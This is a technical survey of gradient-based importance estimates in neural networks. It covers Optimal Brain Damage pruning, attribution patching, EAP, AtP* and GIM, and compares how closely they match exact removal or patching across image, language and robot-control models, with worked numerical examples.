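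Pruning itself can also move a converged network away from its minimum. For example, the loss L = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² is 0 at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, and both gradients are 0. Deleting θ₁ raises the loss to 0.5 and changes the gradient for θ₂ to −1. Deleting θ₂ as well would raise the loss by another 7.5, to 8. OBD's second-order term gives only 4.5 of that increase, and the first-order term it leaves out, (−1)(−3) = 3, accounts for the rest. The original method avoids this error by retraining after each round of pruning so that the network can settle into a new minimum, but many later users kept the formula and skipped the retraining.

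Laurent and colleagues tested how much this matters by pruning three networks in 140 rounds, without retraining between rounds. They removed 98.85% of the weights from a small digit-recognition network and 95.6% from two convolutional networks that classify small photographs, VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network. In each round they ranked the weights by one of four scores: squared size, OBD, the first-order term, or the first-order and diagonal second-order terms together. The table gives the best result for each score, as the change in training loss averaged over five runs.

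| Network | Squared size | OBD | First-order | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Restoring the gradient term to OBD clearly helped on two of the three networks. Before any retraining, validation error in the residual network rose by 49 percentage points with OBD and by 21 with both terms. The first-order score alone did almost as well as both terms, although Laurent and colleagues took its absolute value only after averaging the gradient over examples. That score would have been useless at a true minimum, where the average gradient is zero, but after the first round of deletions the network was no longer at a minimum and the average gradient was informative again.

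On VGG11, however, OBD preserved the training loss about as well as the other Taylor scores. Laurent and colleagues tentatively suggest one possible explanation, which is that OBD estimates something other than the change in loss. The same quantity also causes problems in interpretability.

### A metric that is always flat at the clean run

Conmy and colleagues recommended measuring the effect of activation patching by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal output and its output after the patch. If the model normally gives token *i* the probability pᵢ, and the patched model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

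KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It suits any task, because nobody has to specify which answers to compare. But attribution patching takes the gradient at the clean run, before any patch, where q equals p. The derivative of the divergence with respect to an activation *a* is

−Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) · dqᵢ/da,

and when qᵢ = pᵢ for every token this becomes −Σ dqᵢ/da. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. The first-order score is therefore zero for every component.

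Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and patching a head would change them to 0.5 each. The exact divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37, but attribution patching gives 0. Averaging absolute values doesn't help here, because the gradient is zero on each prompt separately, even in an untrained network, whereas at a minimum of the training loss only the average gradient has to be zero.

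Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using each task's own metric for EAP, such as a difference between logits, instead of KL. ACDC runs each patch instead of approximating its effect, so it could still use KL, and that version beat EAP on one of their three tasks. Another solution is to take the gradient in the contrasting run, as Nanda did when estimating the effect of restoring clean values. The output there differs from the clean output, so the divergence from the clean output generally has a nonzero gradient.

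Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, kept KL as an option with EAP-IG, which takes gradients at blends of the clean and contrasting inputs. They tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "diamonds, and other", where the model should name the category, such as "gems". With KL, EAP-IG found a circuit of up to 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance, while EAP with the task metric got only about halfway. But circuits chosen from exact patching scores also did worse than the KL circuit. Hanna and colleagues took this as a reason for caution, since a circuit can score well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

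### What OBD estimates when the gradient is not zero

Because the KL divergence has no first-order term, the leading term of its Taylor expansion is the second-order one. An appendix by Laurent and colleagues connects this to OBD. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL(original network, changed network) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to its weights. OBD's formula contains the Hessian of the loss, but in practice people replace it with an approximation called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is easier to compute and never gives a negative curvature. For networks that output probabilities, this matrix equals F.

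If the gradient term is dropped and that approximation is used, the score estimates the KL divergence between the original network and the pruned one. The change in loss compares the two networks' log-probabilities for the correct answers, while the divergence compares them for every possible answer, weighted by the probability the original network gave it. OBD depends on convergence to estimate the change in loss, but not to estimate how far the outputs move, because the divergence's first-order term is zero by construction. The divergence estimate is still local and ignores interactions between weights.

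The Fisher information also justifies the absolute first-order score better than the half-normal formula does. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability, with the answers drawn from the network's own predictions. The same holds for the imaginary gate on a feature map, whose gradient on one example is *y*. If the training labels are distributed roughly as the network predicts and *y* averages to zero, the Fisher information for the gate is about σ², and closing the gate has an estimated divergence of ½σ². If the average of |y| is also proportional to σ, it ranks the feature maps in the same order as this second-order estimate, using only first derivatives.

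### Effects that cancel between examples

Averaging can also hide a component's importance even when no gradient is close to zero, because effects of opposite sign cancel. Exact effects cancel in the same way, so this isn't an error in the Taylor approximation.

The next table shows three components, with the effect of removing each on two examples. A positive number means that removal raises the loss.

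| Effects on the two examples | Signed average | Absolute value of the average | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 and −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the signed average shows that the last component is harmful. Taking the absolute value after averaging loses the sign and still misses the component with mixed effects. Taking the absolute value before averaging detects all three components but gives them the same score.

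Molchanov and colleagues, Syed and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues all compute their scores by taking the absolute value before averaging over examples. Molchanov and colleagues' oracle, however, is the absolute change in the average loss, so it takes the average first. Kramár and colleagues' exact contribution differs from their estimate in the same way.

The mismatch has a practical benefit. Suppose the true effects on two prompt pairs are +1.0 and −0.6, which average 0.2, and the estimates are +0.8 and −0.7. Both estimates are reasonable, but their average is 0.05, a quarter of the true value. The average of their absolute values is 0.75, which is far above 0.2 but keeps the component near the top of the list, where exact patching can correct the estimate. To see how common such cancellation is, Kramár and colleagues divided the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of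 their absolute values, then subtracted the result from 1. This gives 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They found that effects often cancelled on prompts where the model must work out which of two named people receives something, but they didn't test how many components a signed score would have missed as a result.

A drawback of absolute values is that random errors no longer cancel as one adds examples, as they do in a signed average. If a component has no effect and its estimates are normal noise with standard deviation σ, its score settles at about 0.8σ however many prompts one uses. Absolute values also don't help with a component that matters only on rare inputs. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded to one particular name. An effect of 0.6 on one of their 120 prompt pairs, and none on the others, would average 0.005 whether or not one takes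 absolute values.

How much the lost sign matters depends on the purpose. Some feature maps in Molchanov and colleagues' network slightly raised the training loss, so deleting any one of them would have lowered it. The signed oracle deletes these first, but it preserved accuracy less well than the absolute oracle. Their explanation is that a large change in the loss in either direction disturbs the network, and the disturbances accumulate.

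In circuit discovery, Hanna and colleagues note that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better, but would discard the components that reduce performance. They chose edges by absolute score because they wanted a complete account of the behaviour, including the components that work against it. Identifying those components still requires the signed scores. The signed and absolute averages use the same per-example scores, so keeping both takes no extra forward or backward passes.

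## How closely first-order scores match exact removal

The direct way to check first-order scores is to remove components one at a time and compare the exact effects with the scores. Researchers have done this for image networks, small language models and, in 2026, models that control robots. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to none, partly because the studies used different statistics to measure agreement.

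### What each statistic reveals and hides

Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of exact effects against estimates follows a straight line. It ignores scale, so estimates that are all half the correct size still get a perfect 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's calculation to the components' ranks, so it ignores sizes and uses only their order.

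Suppose 99 of 100 components have exact effects of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and the last one has an effect of 1,000. One estimate is correct for the 99 but gives the last component 0. Its Spearman correlation with the exact effects is 0.94, and its Pearson correlation is 0.12. An engineer who trusted this estimate because of its high Spearman correlation would delete the most important component first. Another estimate is correct for the largest component but puts the other 99 in reverse order. Its Pearson correlation is 0.83, and its Spearman correlation is −0.94.

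Top-k recall is the share of the k largest exact effects that also appear among the k largest estimates. In the example, the first estimate has a recall of 0 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 10, while the second has a recall of 1 for k = 1 and 0.1 for k = 10. Recall suits a search for important components, but it doesn't measure whether the rest are in the right order.

Of these measures, only relative error (the size of the mistake divided by the size of the exact effect) would detect that every estimate was half the correct size. But it grows without limit as the exact effect approaches zero, so a few components that hardly matter can dominate the average.

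### Feature maps in image networks

Molchanov and colleagues (2016) used Spearman correlation to compare several scores with the absolute version of the oracle in five networks. Four were adapted to recognise birds or flowers. The fifth was AlexNet on ImageNet, a large general image collection, for which they used 5,000 training images. Each cell below gives the average correlation within layers, then the correlation across all layers together.

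| Network and data | First-order score | OBD | Mean activation | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.33 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.23 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
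| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.44 |

The figures across layers use scores normalised by layer, except for OBD. The first-order score did best on all four adapted networks. On ImageNet, it tied with OBD within layers but did worse than OBD across layers. Even the weight norm reached 0.67 across layers on ImageNet without normalisation.

Without normalisation, the first-order score's correlation across layers fell to between 0.02 and 0.37. Part of this drop probably comes from dividing each score by the number of positions in the map, rather than from the Taylor approximation itself. Normalisation would have cancelled the effect of that division. In VGG-16, a map in the first layer has 256 times as many positions as one in the last, because four rounds of pooling separate the two layers and each keeps a quarter of the positions.

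Agreement also varied with depth. In the bird network, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and rose to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last.

Three years later, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, got much closer to the oracle. They defined importance as the squared change in loss, which gives the same ranking as the absolute change. To estimate it, they attached a gate to each channel, averaged the gate's gradient over a small batch of images and squared the average.

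The gate's position strongly affected how closely the scores matched exact removal. Many image networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. In an 18-layer residual network trained on small photographs, the Spearman correlation between first-order scores and exact removal for the first convolution of each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it.

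Molchanov and colleagues attribute the drop to the normalisation. The likely mechanism is that the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch during training, so halving a channel before the step changes almost nothing after it. The gate's gradient over the batch is therefore close to zero, although fully closing the gate removes everything the channel contributes. The gradients on single images need not be zero, and when they used those instead, the correlation with the gate placed before the step recovered to 0.642.

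They then tested three larger networks on ImageNet, using a few thousand images and placing the gate after normalisation. The last column shows a score computed from layer outputs, as in the 2016 paper.

| Network | Spearman, within layers | Spearman, all layers | Pearson, all layers | Output-based score: Spearman, within / all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.586 / 0.287 |
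| VGG11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.581 / 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.699 / 0.472 |

On VGG11, the output-based score reached 0.968 across all layers but only 0.581 within them. This can happen when some layers matter much more than others and the score orders the layers correctly but ranks the channels within each layer poorly. The newer score ranked the VGG11 channels almost perfectly, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.798, so it predicted the channels' order much better than the sizes of their effects.

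A high correlation with the oracle also doesn't guarantee good pruning. In the 18-layer network, OBD had a Spearman correlation of 0.901 across all layers, but it pruned poorly without retraining afterwards. The correlation was calculated from squared estimates, to match the oracle, while the pruning run used the signed estimates, as the original method prescribes, and so removed channels with negative estimates first.

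The oracle depends on which images are used to compute it. Molchanov and colleagues computed it from training images and again from test images, and the two versions had a correlation of 95.67%. Repeating the ImageNet comparison with the test images changed the entries by 0.04 on average and left the methods in the same order. A lead of a few hundredths for one score over another is therefore no larger than the effect of switching images.

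### Edges and learned features in language models

In 2023, Syed and colleagues found a weaker match in a small four-layer language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They compared each edge's EAP score with the effect of exact patching, which replaced the edge's value with its value from a contrasting prompt. R² was 0.27, equivalent to a Pearson correlation of about 0.52.

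The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope doesn't establish this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here was 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02, which means the estimates were spread out about as widely as the exact effects. Estimates of the right overall size but with this much random error would give the same slope.

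Some edges, however, clearly had exaggerated scores. For the edge with the largest estimate, exact patching slightly *increased* the logit difference, while EAP predicted a much larger increase. To see why, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's value from the clean to the contrasting one in small steps and ran the model at each step. The metric followed a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter. For example, if the metric changed by 4λ − 3λ² after a fraction λ of the way, the initial slope would predict a total change of 4, but the actual change would be 1.

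The other badly overestimated edges they examined had the same shape, and all started at the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and their positions before the first layer. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input. The model never receives a token halfway between two words, so its response to the first small step towards another word may poorly predict its response to that word.

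Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a similar check on learned features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. A sparse autoencoder, the auxiliary network that extracts the features, rewrites an activation as

activation = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Patching a feature changes only fᵢ. The prompts came in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric was the difference between the log-probabilities of the singular and plural verbs.

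They found that attribution patching estimated the effects accurately for features and for the error terms ε, except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where the estimates were too small. Both studies found errors near the input, but in opposite directions. Nanda worried more about underestimates, and Kramár and colleagues designed their version of attribution patching to catch them.

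### Two robot models with opposite results

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. In the October 2026 preprint *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi tested attribution patching on two of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: swapping in synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

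The components were the outputs of attention blocks in the part of each model that generates movements. Wulff and Cangelosi used the gradient on the corrupted run to estimate the effect of restoring the clean activation. They then patched selected layers exactly.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

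Neither of the first two correlations for π0.5 is statistically significant. The Pearson correlation's p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 points. That is enough to rule out a correlation close to GR00T's, but not to show that the correlation is exactly zero.

Reversed directions produced the worst errors. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching predicted small positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. For the other corruptions, the estimates were mostly too small. The paper's descriptions of where this happened don't quite agree. One passage places the largest discrepancies in the early layers, while another describes fairly good tracking there and growing underestimates in later layers.

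It isn't clear why the two models differ. GR00T's movement generator receives the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, while π0.5's movement generator shares its attention with the language part of the model. Wulff and Cangelosi offer only as a hypothesis that such differences explain the models' behaviour, since the models also differ in other ways. They suggest that reversed directions may trigger a threshold or saturation effect in π0.5. The metric may also contribute. It is the models' training loss, and both versions had extra training on the same set of tasks, so average gradients may be small. Corrupting the instruction also affected π0.5 less, which would keep the corrupted run closer to where gradients are small.

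### Variation between prompts and settings

The exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, although all these comparisons treat it as fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the edges of GPT-2 small, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across prompts divided by the absolute mean). The two tasks were to work out which of two people receives something and to complete a year later than a given one.

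The coefficient of variation was often about 0.5 for exact effects but often exceeded 1 for EAP scores. If the values follow a normal distribution, an edge has the opposite sign to its average on about 2% of prompts when the coefficient is 0.5, and on about 16% when it is 1. Doubling the coefficient also quadruples the number of prompts needed to estimate the mean with the same relative precision.

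Méloux and colleagues describe the extra variation as noise from the approximation. In absolute terms, EAP scores generally varied less than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor, which made their coefficient of variation higher. Shrinking every effect by the same factor would leave the coefficient unchanged, so EAP must distort some prompts more than others. The coefficient can't distinguish random error from a systematic underestimate on certain prompts, and it doesn't measure whether the estimated and exact averages agree.

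Small changes in the scores can change a circuit substantially, because each edge is either included or excluded. To test this for EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and extracted a circuit from each sample. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.561 across three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72% of their edges. The Llama circuits were less stable than those from GPT-2 small.

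Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799, but one of the three tasks had no paraphrased prompts, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is less reassuring about rephrasing. It argues that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so the circuit changes because the model's computation changes. Its new method, CEAP, is meant to reduce the variation from drawing a new batch of data. A circuit's faithfulness also varies from one example to the next, but the paper considers this mostly harmless because the extreme values often come from how the measure is defined.

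Changing the method's settings had the largest effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averages the scores and which replacement values it uses reduced the overlap with the reference circuit to 0.086 on the year task. But those circuits had only 10 and 28 edges, three of them shared, and the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the error rate gave no reason to prefer either. On the task with two people, every variant disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it matters less whether those circuits resemble one another.

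### Where agreement is good, and which results can be compared

| Study | Component | New value | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | feature map | zero | training images | Spearman 0.58–0.81 within layers |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2019 | channel, gate after normalisation | zero | a few thousand ImageNet images | Spearman 0.85–0.97 within layers |
| Syed and colleagues | edge | value on the contrasting prompt | Python documentation prompts | R² 0.27 |
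| Marks and colleagues | learned feature | value on the contrasting prompt | sentence pairs | accurate except near the input |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | attention output of a layer | clean value, inserted into the corrupted run | 10,000 robot steps | Pearson 0.946 and 0.089 |

This table can't be read as a ranking of component types. The pruning studies compare absolute or squared effects, so an estimate with the wrong sign can still count as correct. In π0.5, wrong signs were among the worst errors. The correlation also depends on how widely the exact effects vary. If a few components have very large effects and the rest have almost none, a fairly crude estimate can have a high Pearson correlation with the exact effects.

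Depth alone doesn't predict how accurate the estimates are. Agreement was best in the first layer of VGG-16, but worst in the parts nearest the input in both language models. The reason may be that the values between the old one and the new one are more meaningful in an image network. A feature map at half strength resembles the response to a fainter image, which the network can handle, but half of one word's embedding plus half of another's doesn't correspond to any text.

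The size of a component doesn't reliably predict how accurate its estimate will be either. In Nanda's experience, estimates are better for small components than for large ones, and the results for learned features fit that. But estimates for whole attention outputs in GR00T were far more accurate than those for single edges in the Python model.

Comparisons that change one thing within a single study are the most informative. Moving the gate to the other side of batch normalisation lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 for the same channels in the same network. In π0.5, errors at the same layers were much larger when the corrupted instruction reversed a direction than when it replaced a word with a synonym. A correlation measured on one model with one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence about other models or other kinds of replacement.

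## Saturated attention, cancelling paths and altered backward passes

In Molchanov and colleagues' image network, importance scores poorly matched the effect of exact removal when the gate came just before batch normalisation. Several operations in transformers can distort a gradient in a similar way: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer, the nonlinear activation function in every neuron, and the multiplication of two activations in some parts of the model.

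Since 2024, several groups have kept the product of displacement and gradient but changed how the backward pass computes the gradient through these operations. Most of their methods need about as much computation as attribution patching, but they don't all estimate the same quantity. AtP\* (2024) is designed to match exact patching of one component more closely, while GIM (2025) is designed to estimate the effect of changing several related attention scores together.

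### A key with almost no gradient

Each time an attention head compares a query with a key, it gets a score *a*, and the softmax turns the scores for all the keys into weights that add up to 1:

sⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / Σₖ e^(aₖ).

With only two positions, the weight on the first is the S-shaped sigmoid function of the difference *d* between the two scores, s = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose *d* is 6 on the clean prompt, so the first position gets a weight of 0.9975. Patching in the first key from a contrasting prompt lowers *d* to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.878. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope of the sigmoid at the clean value, s(1 − s) ≈ 0.0025, by the displacement of −8, which gives −0.020. It therefore underestimates the change in attention by a factor of more than 40. The error is due to saturation, meaning that the sigmoid is nearly flat at the clean value, although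 it falls steeply at lower values of *d*.

The estimate is close for the same patch in the opposite direction. At *d* = −2 the slope is 0.105, so moving back up by 8 has an estimated effect of +0.840, compared with an exact +0.878. The estimate is too large when the patch starts from the steep middle of the curve. Going from *d* = 0 to *d* = 8 has an estimated effect of +2, which is impossible for a weight that starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. The exact change is +0.4997.

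Real attention heads read from many positions, but Kramár and colleagues point out that the weight on one position still follows a sigmoid when only that position's key changes. They ranked attention components in the language model Pythia-12B by exact effect and by attribution patching, then compared the rankings. Attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low, and in many of these cases the patch substantially changed an attention weight.

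### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\* avoids this error by calculating the softmax exactly and using a linear approximation only for what comes after it. For a query, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to find the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
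3. Combine the contrasting query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the patch would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by that weight's gradient, and add up the results.

In the two-position example, suppose the metric has a gradient of 2 with respect to the first weight and 0 with respect to the second. If patching the query moves *d* from 6 to −2, the estimated effect is −0.878 × 2 = −1.76, whereas ordinary attribution patching would give −0.04.

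Keys take more work because every later position can attend to the same key. For a prompt of *T* tokens there are *T* keys to patch, each affects up to *T* queries, and each query has up to *T* weights to recalculate, so the obvious method takes on the order of T³ steps. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² with a property of the softmax: when one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a patch lowers the first to 0.2, the remaining 0.8 must split three to one, giving 0.6 and 0.2. The new weight on the patched key therefore determines all the others. Writing gₖ for the gradient with respect to weight *k*, the estimated effect through one query is

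(change in sₜ) / (1 − sₜ) × (gₜ − Σₖ sₖgₖ),

where *t* is the position of the patched key. The sum at the end is the same for every key, so the program calculates it once per query. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues apply the same idea to neurons by patching them after the activation function instead of before it. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −4 on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrasting one. The slope at −4 is zero, so an estimate based on the neuron's input is also zero. But the neuron's output changes from 0 to 2, and an estimate based on the output uses that change. Exact patching gives the same result before or after the activation function.

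The correction linearizes everything after the patched head's attention weights. It therefore doesn't help with an early neuron whose importance comes from changing a query several layers later. The gradient for that neuron still passes through the later head's softmax uncorrected, and if that softmax is saturated, the neuron's score will be too small.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

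Kramár and colleagues found another cause of near-zero scores. A component's output affects the model's output both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that take it as input. These two effects often have opposite signs, so they can cancel.

Suppose patching a component changes the metric by +10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for an exact total of +1. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, it gives −9.99 for the indirect effect and 0.01 for the total, which is a hundred times too small.

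The second change in AtP\*, called GradDrop, disturbs this cancellation. It sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, as if that contribution stayed at its clean value, and estimates the effect of every component again. After doing this for each of the *L* layers in turn, it calculates

GradDrop score = 1/(L − 1) × Σₗ |estimate with layer *l* dropped|.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the layer that contains the component always gives zero.

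In the example, suppose the model has 10 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 leaves an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other eight leaves 0.01. The score is 10.08 / 9 = 1.12, which happens to be close to the exact effect of 1. In a model with 37 layers, the same component would score 0.29, so GradDrop doesn't measure the effect's size reliably. It also discards the sign. But 0.29 is 29 times as large as the original estimate, which may be enough for a researcher to notice the component.

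GradDrop should change the scores of most components only a little. If only 5 of 37 layers matter to a component's effect, dropping any of the others leaves its estimate unchanged, so its GradDrop score must be at least 31/36, or 86%, of its ordinary score.

GradDrop misses cancellation inside a single layer. If two heads in layer 7 contribute +10 and −9.99 to the effect, dropping that layer removes both, and dropping any other layer leaves their total at 0.01. The method also needs *L* more backward passes than attribution patching, or about half as many more if the program reuses intermediate results.

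### Results on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights. In one prompt pair, the model had to name the country of a city, which was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. In another, Michael and Jessica went to a bar and the model had to work out who received a drink. A third pair consisted of two unrelated pieces of text. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They judged the method by how many forward passes it needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, including the passes used to check each candidate exactly.

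Ordinary attribution patching already did better than every alternative tested, such as patching random groups of components and inferring each component's effect from the results. On the city prompt, most of the further improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop mainly recovered a few neurons that attribution patching had missed. The comparison for finding 90% of the most important components, instead of all of them, showed that AtP\* had missed only a small minority.

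To check whether cancellation caused the neurons' low scores, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. For the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well, because the direct effect was much larger than the total effect left after later layers responded. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation lowered its score, the cancelling effects must both have been indirect.

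Attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective with the unrelated texts, so neither method needed carefully matched prompts to work. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because when a component's effects cancel on one pair, they often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For a larger set, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

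All of these comparisons concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues did not report how closely the sizes of the estimates matched the exact effects.

### When the exact effect is small as well

AtP\* uses exact patching as its standard of correctness. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that exact patching of one component at a time can underestimate a component's importance, because the rest of the attention head compensates.

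Suppose a head reads from three positions with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.98. Removing the first position's score by setting it to minus infinity makes the softmax redistribute that position's weight to the other two. The second position's weight rises to 0.96, so the output falls by only 0.02. Removing the second score alone has the same effect. Removing both makes the output 0, a fall of 0.98, although the separate effects add up to only 0.04.

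Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. They compare it to a firing squad in which either of two shots would be fatal. Stopping one soldier from firing would not prevent the death, so testing each soldier separately would suggest that neither was responsible.

The gradient also becomes small in this situation. Raising one score increases its own weight at a rate of sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight at a rate of sₖsⱼ. Because the weights add up to 1, the chain rule gives

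∂m/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

A position contributes little to this sum if its weight sₖ is small, or if its gradient gₖ is close to gⱼ. When every position with a substantial weight holds similar information, each term is small for one reason or the other. If the metric is the head's output, the gradient for the first score in the example is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0098.

That small value fairly describes what happens when only one score changes. In the earlier saturation example, however, the exact effect was large and the gradient did not predict it. A method that enlarges the gradient therefore moves closer to exact patching under saturation, but may move further from it under self-repair.

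Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by weight times gradient, and kept cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients (a standard deviation less than a tenth of the mean). Every input contained such cases, averaging between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

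### Three changes to the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally but changes the backward pass in three ways. It uses the same number of passes as edge attribution patching (EAP).

The first change recalculates the softmax at a higher *temperature* before taking its gradient. It divides all the scores by a constant, here 2, which makes the weights more even. In the three-position example, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. With these weights, the gradient formula gives 0.042, about four times the ordinary value. Because the small weight has grown, the difference between its value and the other two has more effect on the gradient.

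The higher temperature also helps with saturation. It reduces a score difference of 6 to 3, where the slope multiplied by the displacement of −8 predicts a change in weight of −0.36 before any constant rescaling. This is still less than half of the exact −0.878, but much closer than the earlier estimate of −0.020. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on experiments with one Gemma model on two datasets, so there is no theoretical reason to expect an exact result in either example.

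The second change concerns layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything else becomes larger. GIM treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Nanda had already recommended this for attribution patching of large components, and Kramár and colleagues expected it to help but did not test it.

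A simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length shows the advantage and the drawback. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and the metric is the first entry after normalisation, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Component removed | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Length held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that writes 3 in the first entry | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| The one that writes 4 in the second entry | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |

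Holding the length fixed gives the correct effect for the component whose output the metric measures directly. But it gives zero effect for the other component, which affects the metric only by changing the length.

GIM's third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. For the square of an activation, the first-order score for removal is twice the exact change, because both factors depend on the activation and the gradient adds the effect of each factor as if the other were fixed. Halving the gradient therefore makes the score exact. GIM applies this to the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two branches of a gated MLP block.

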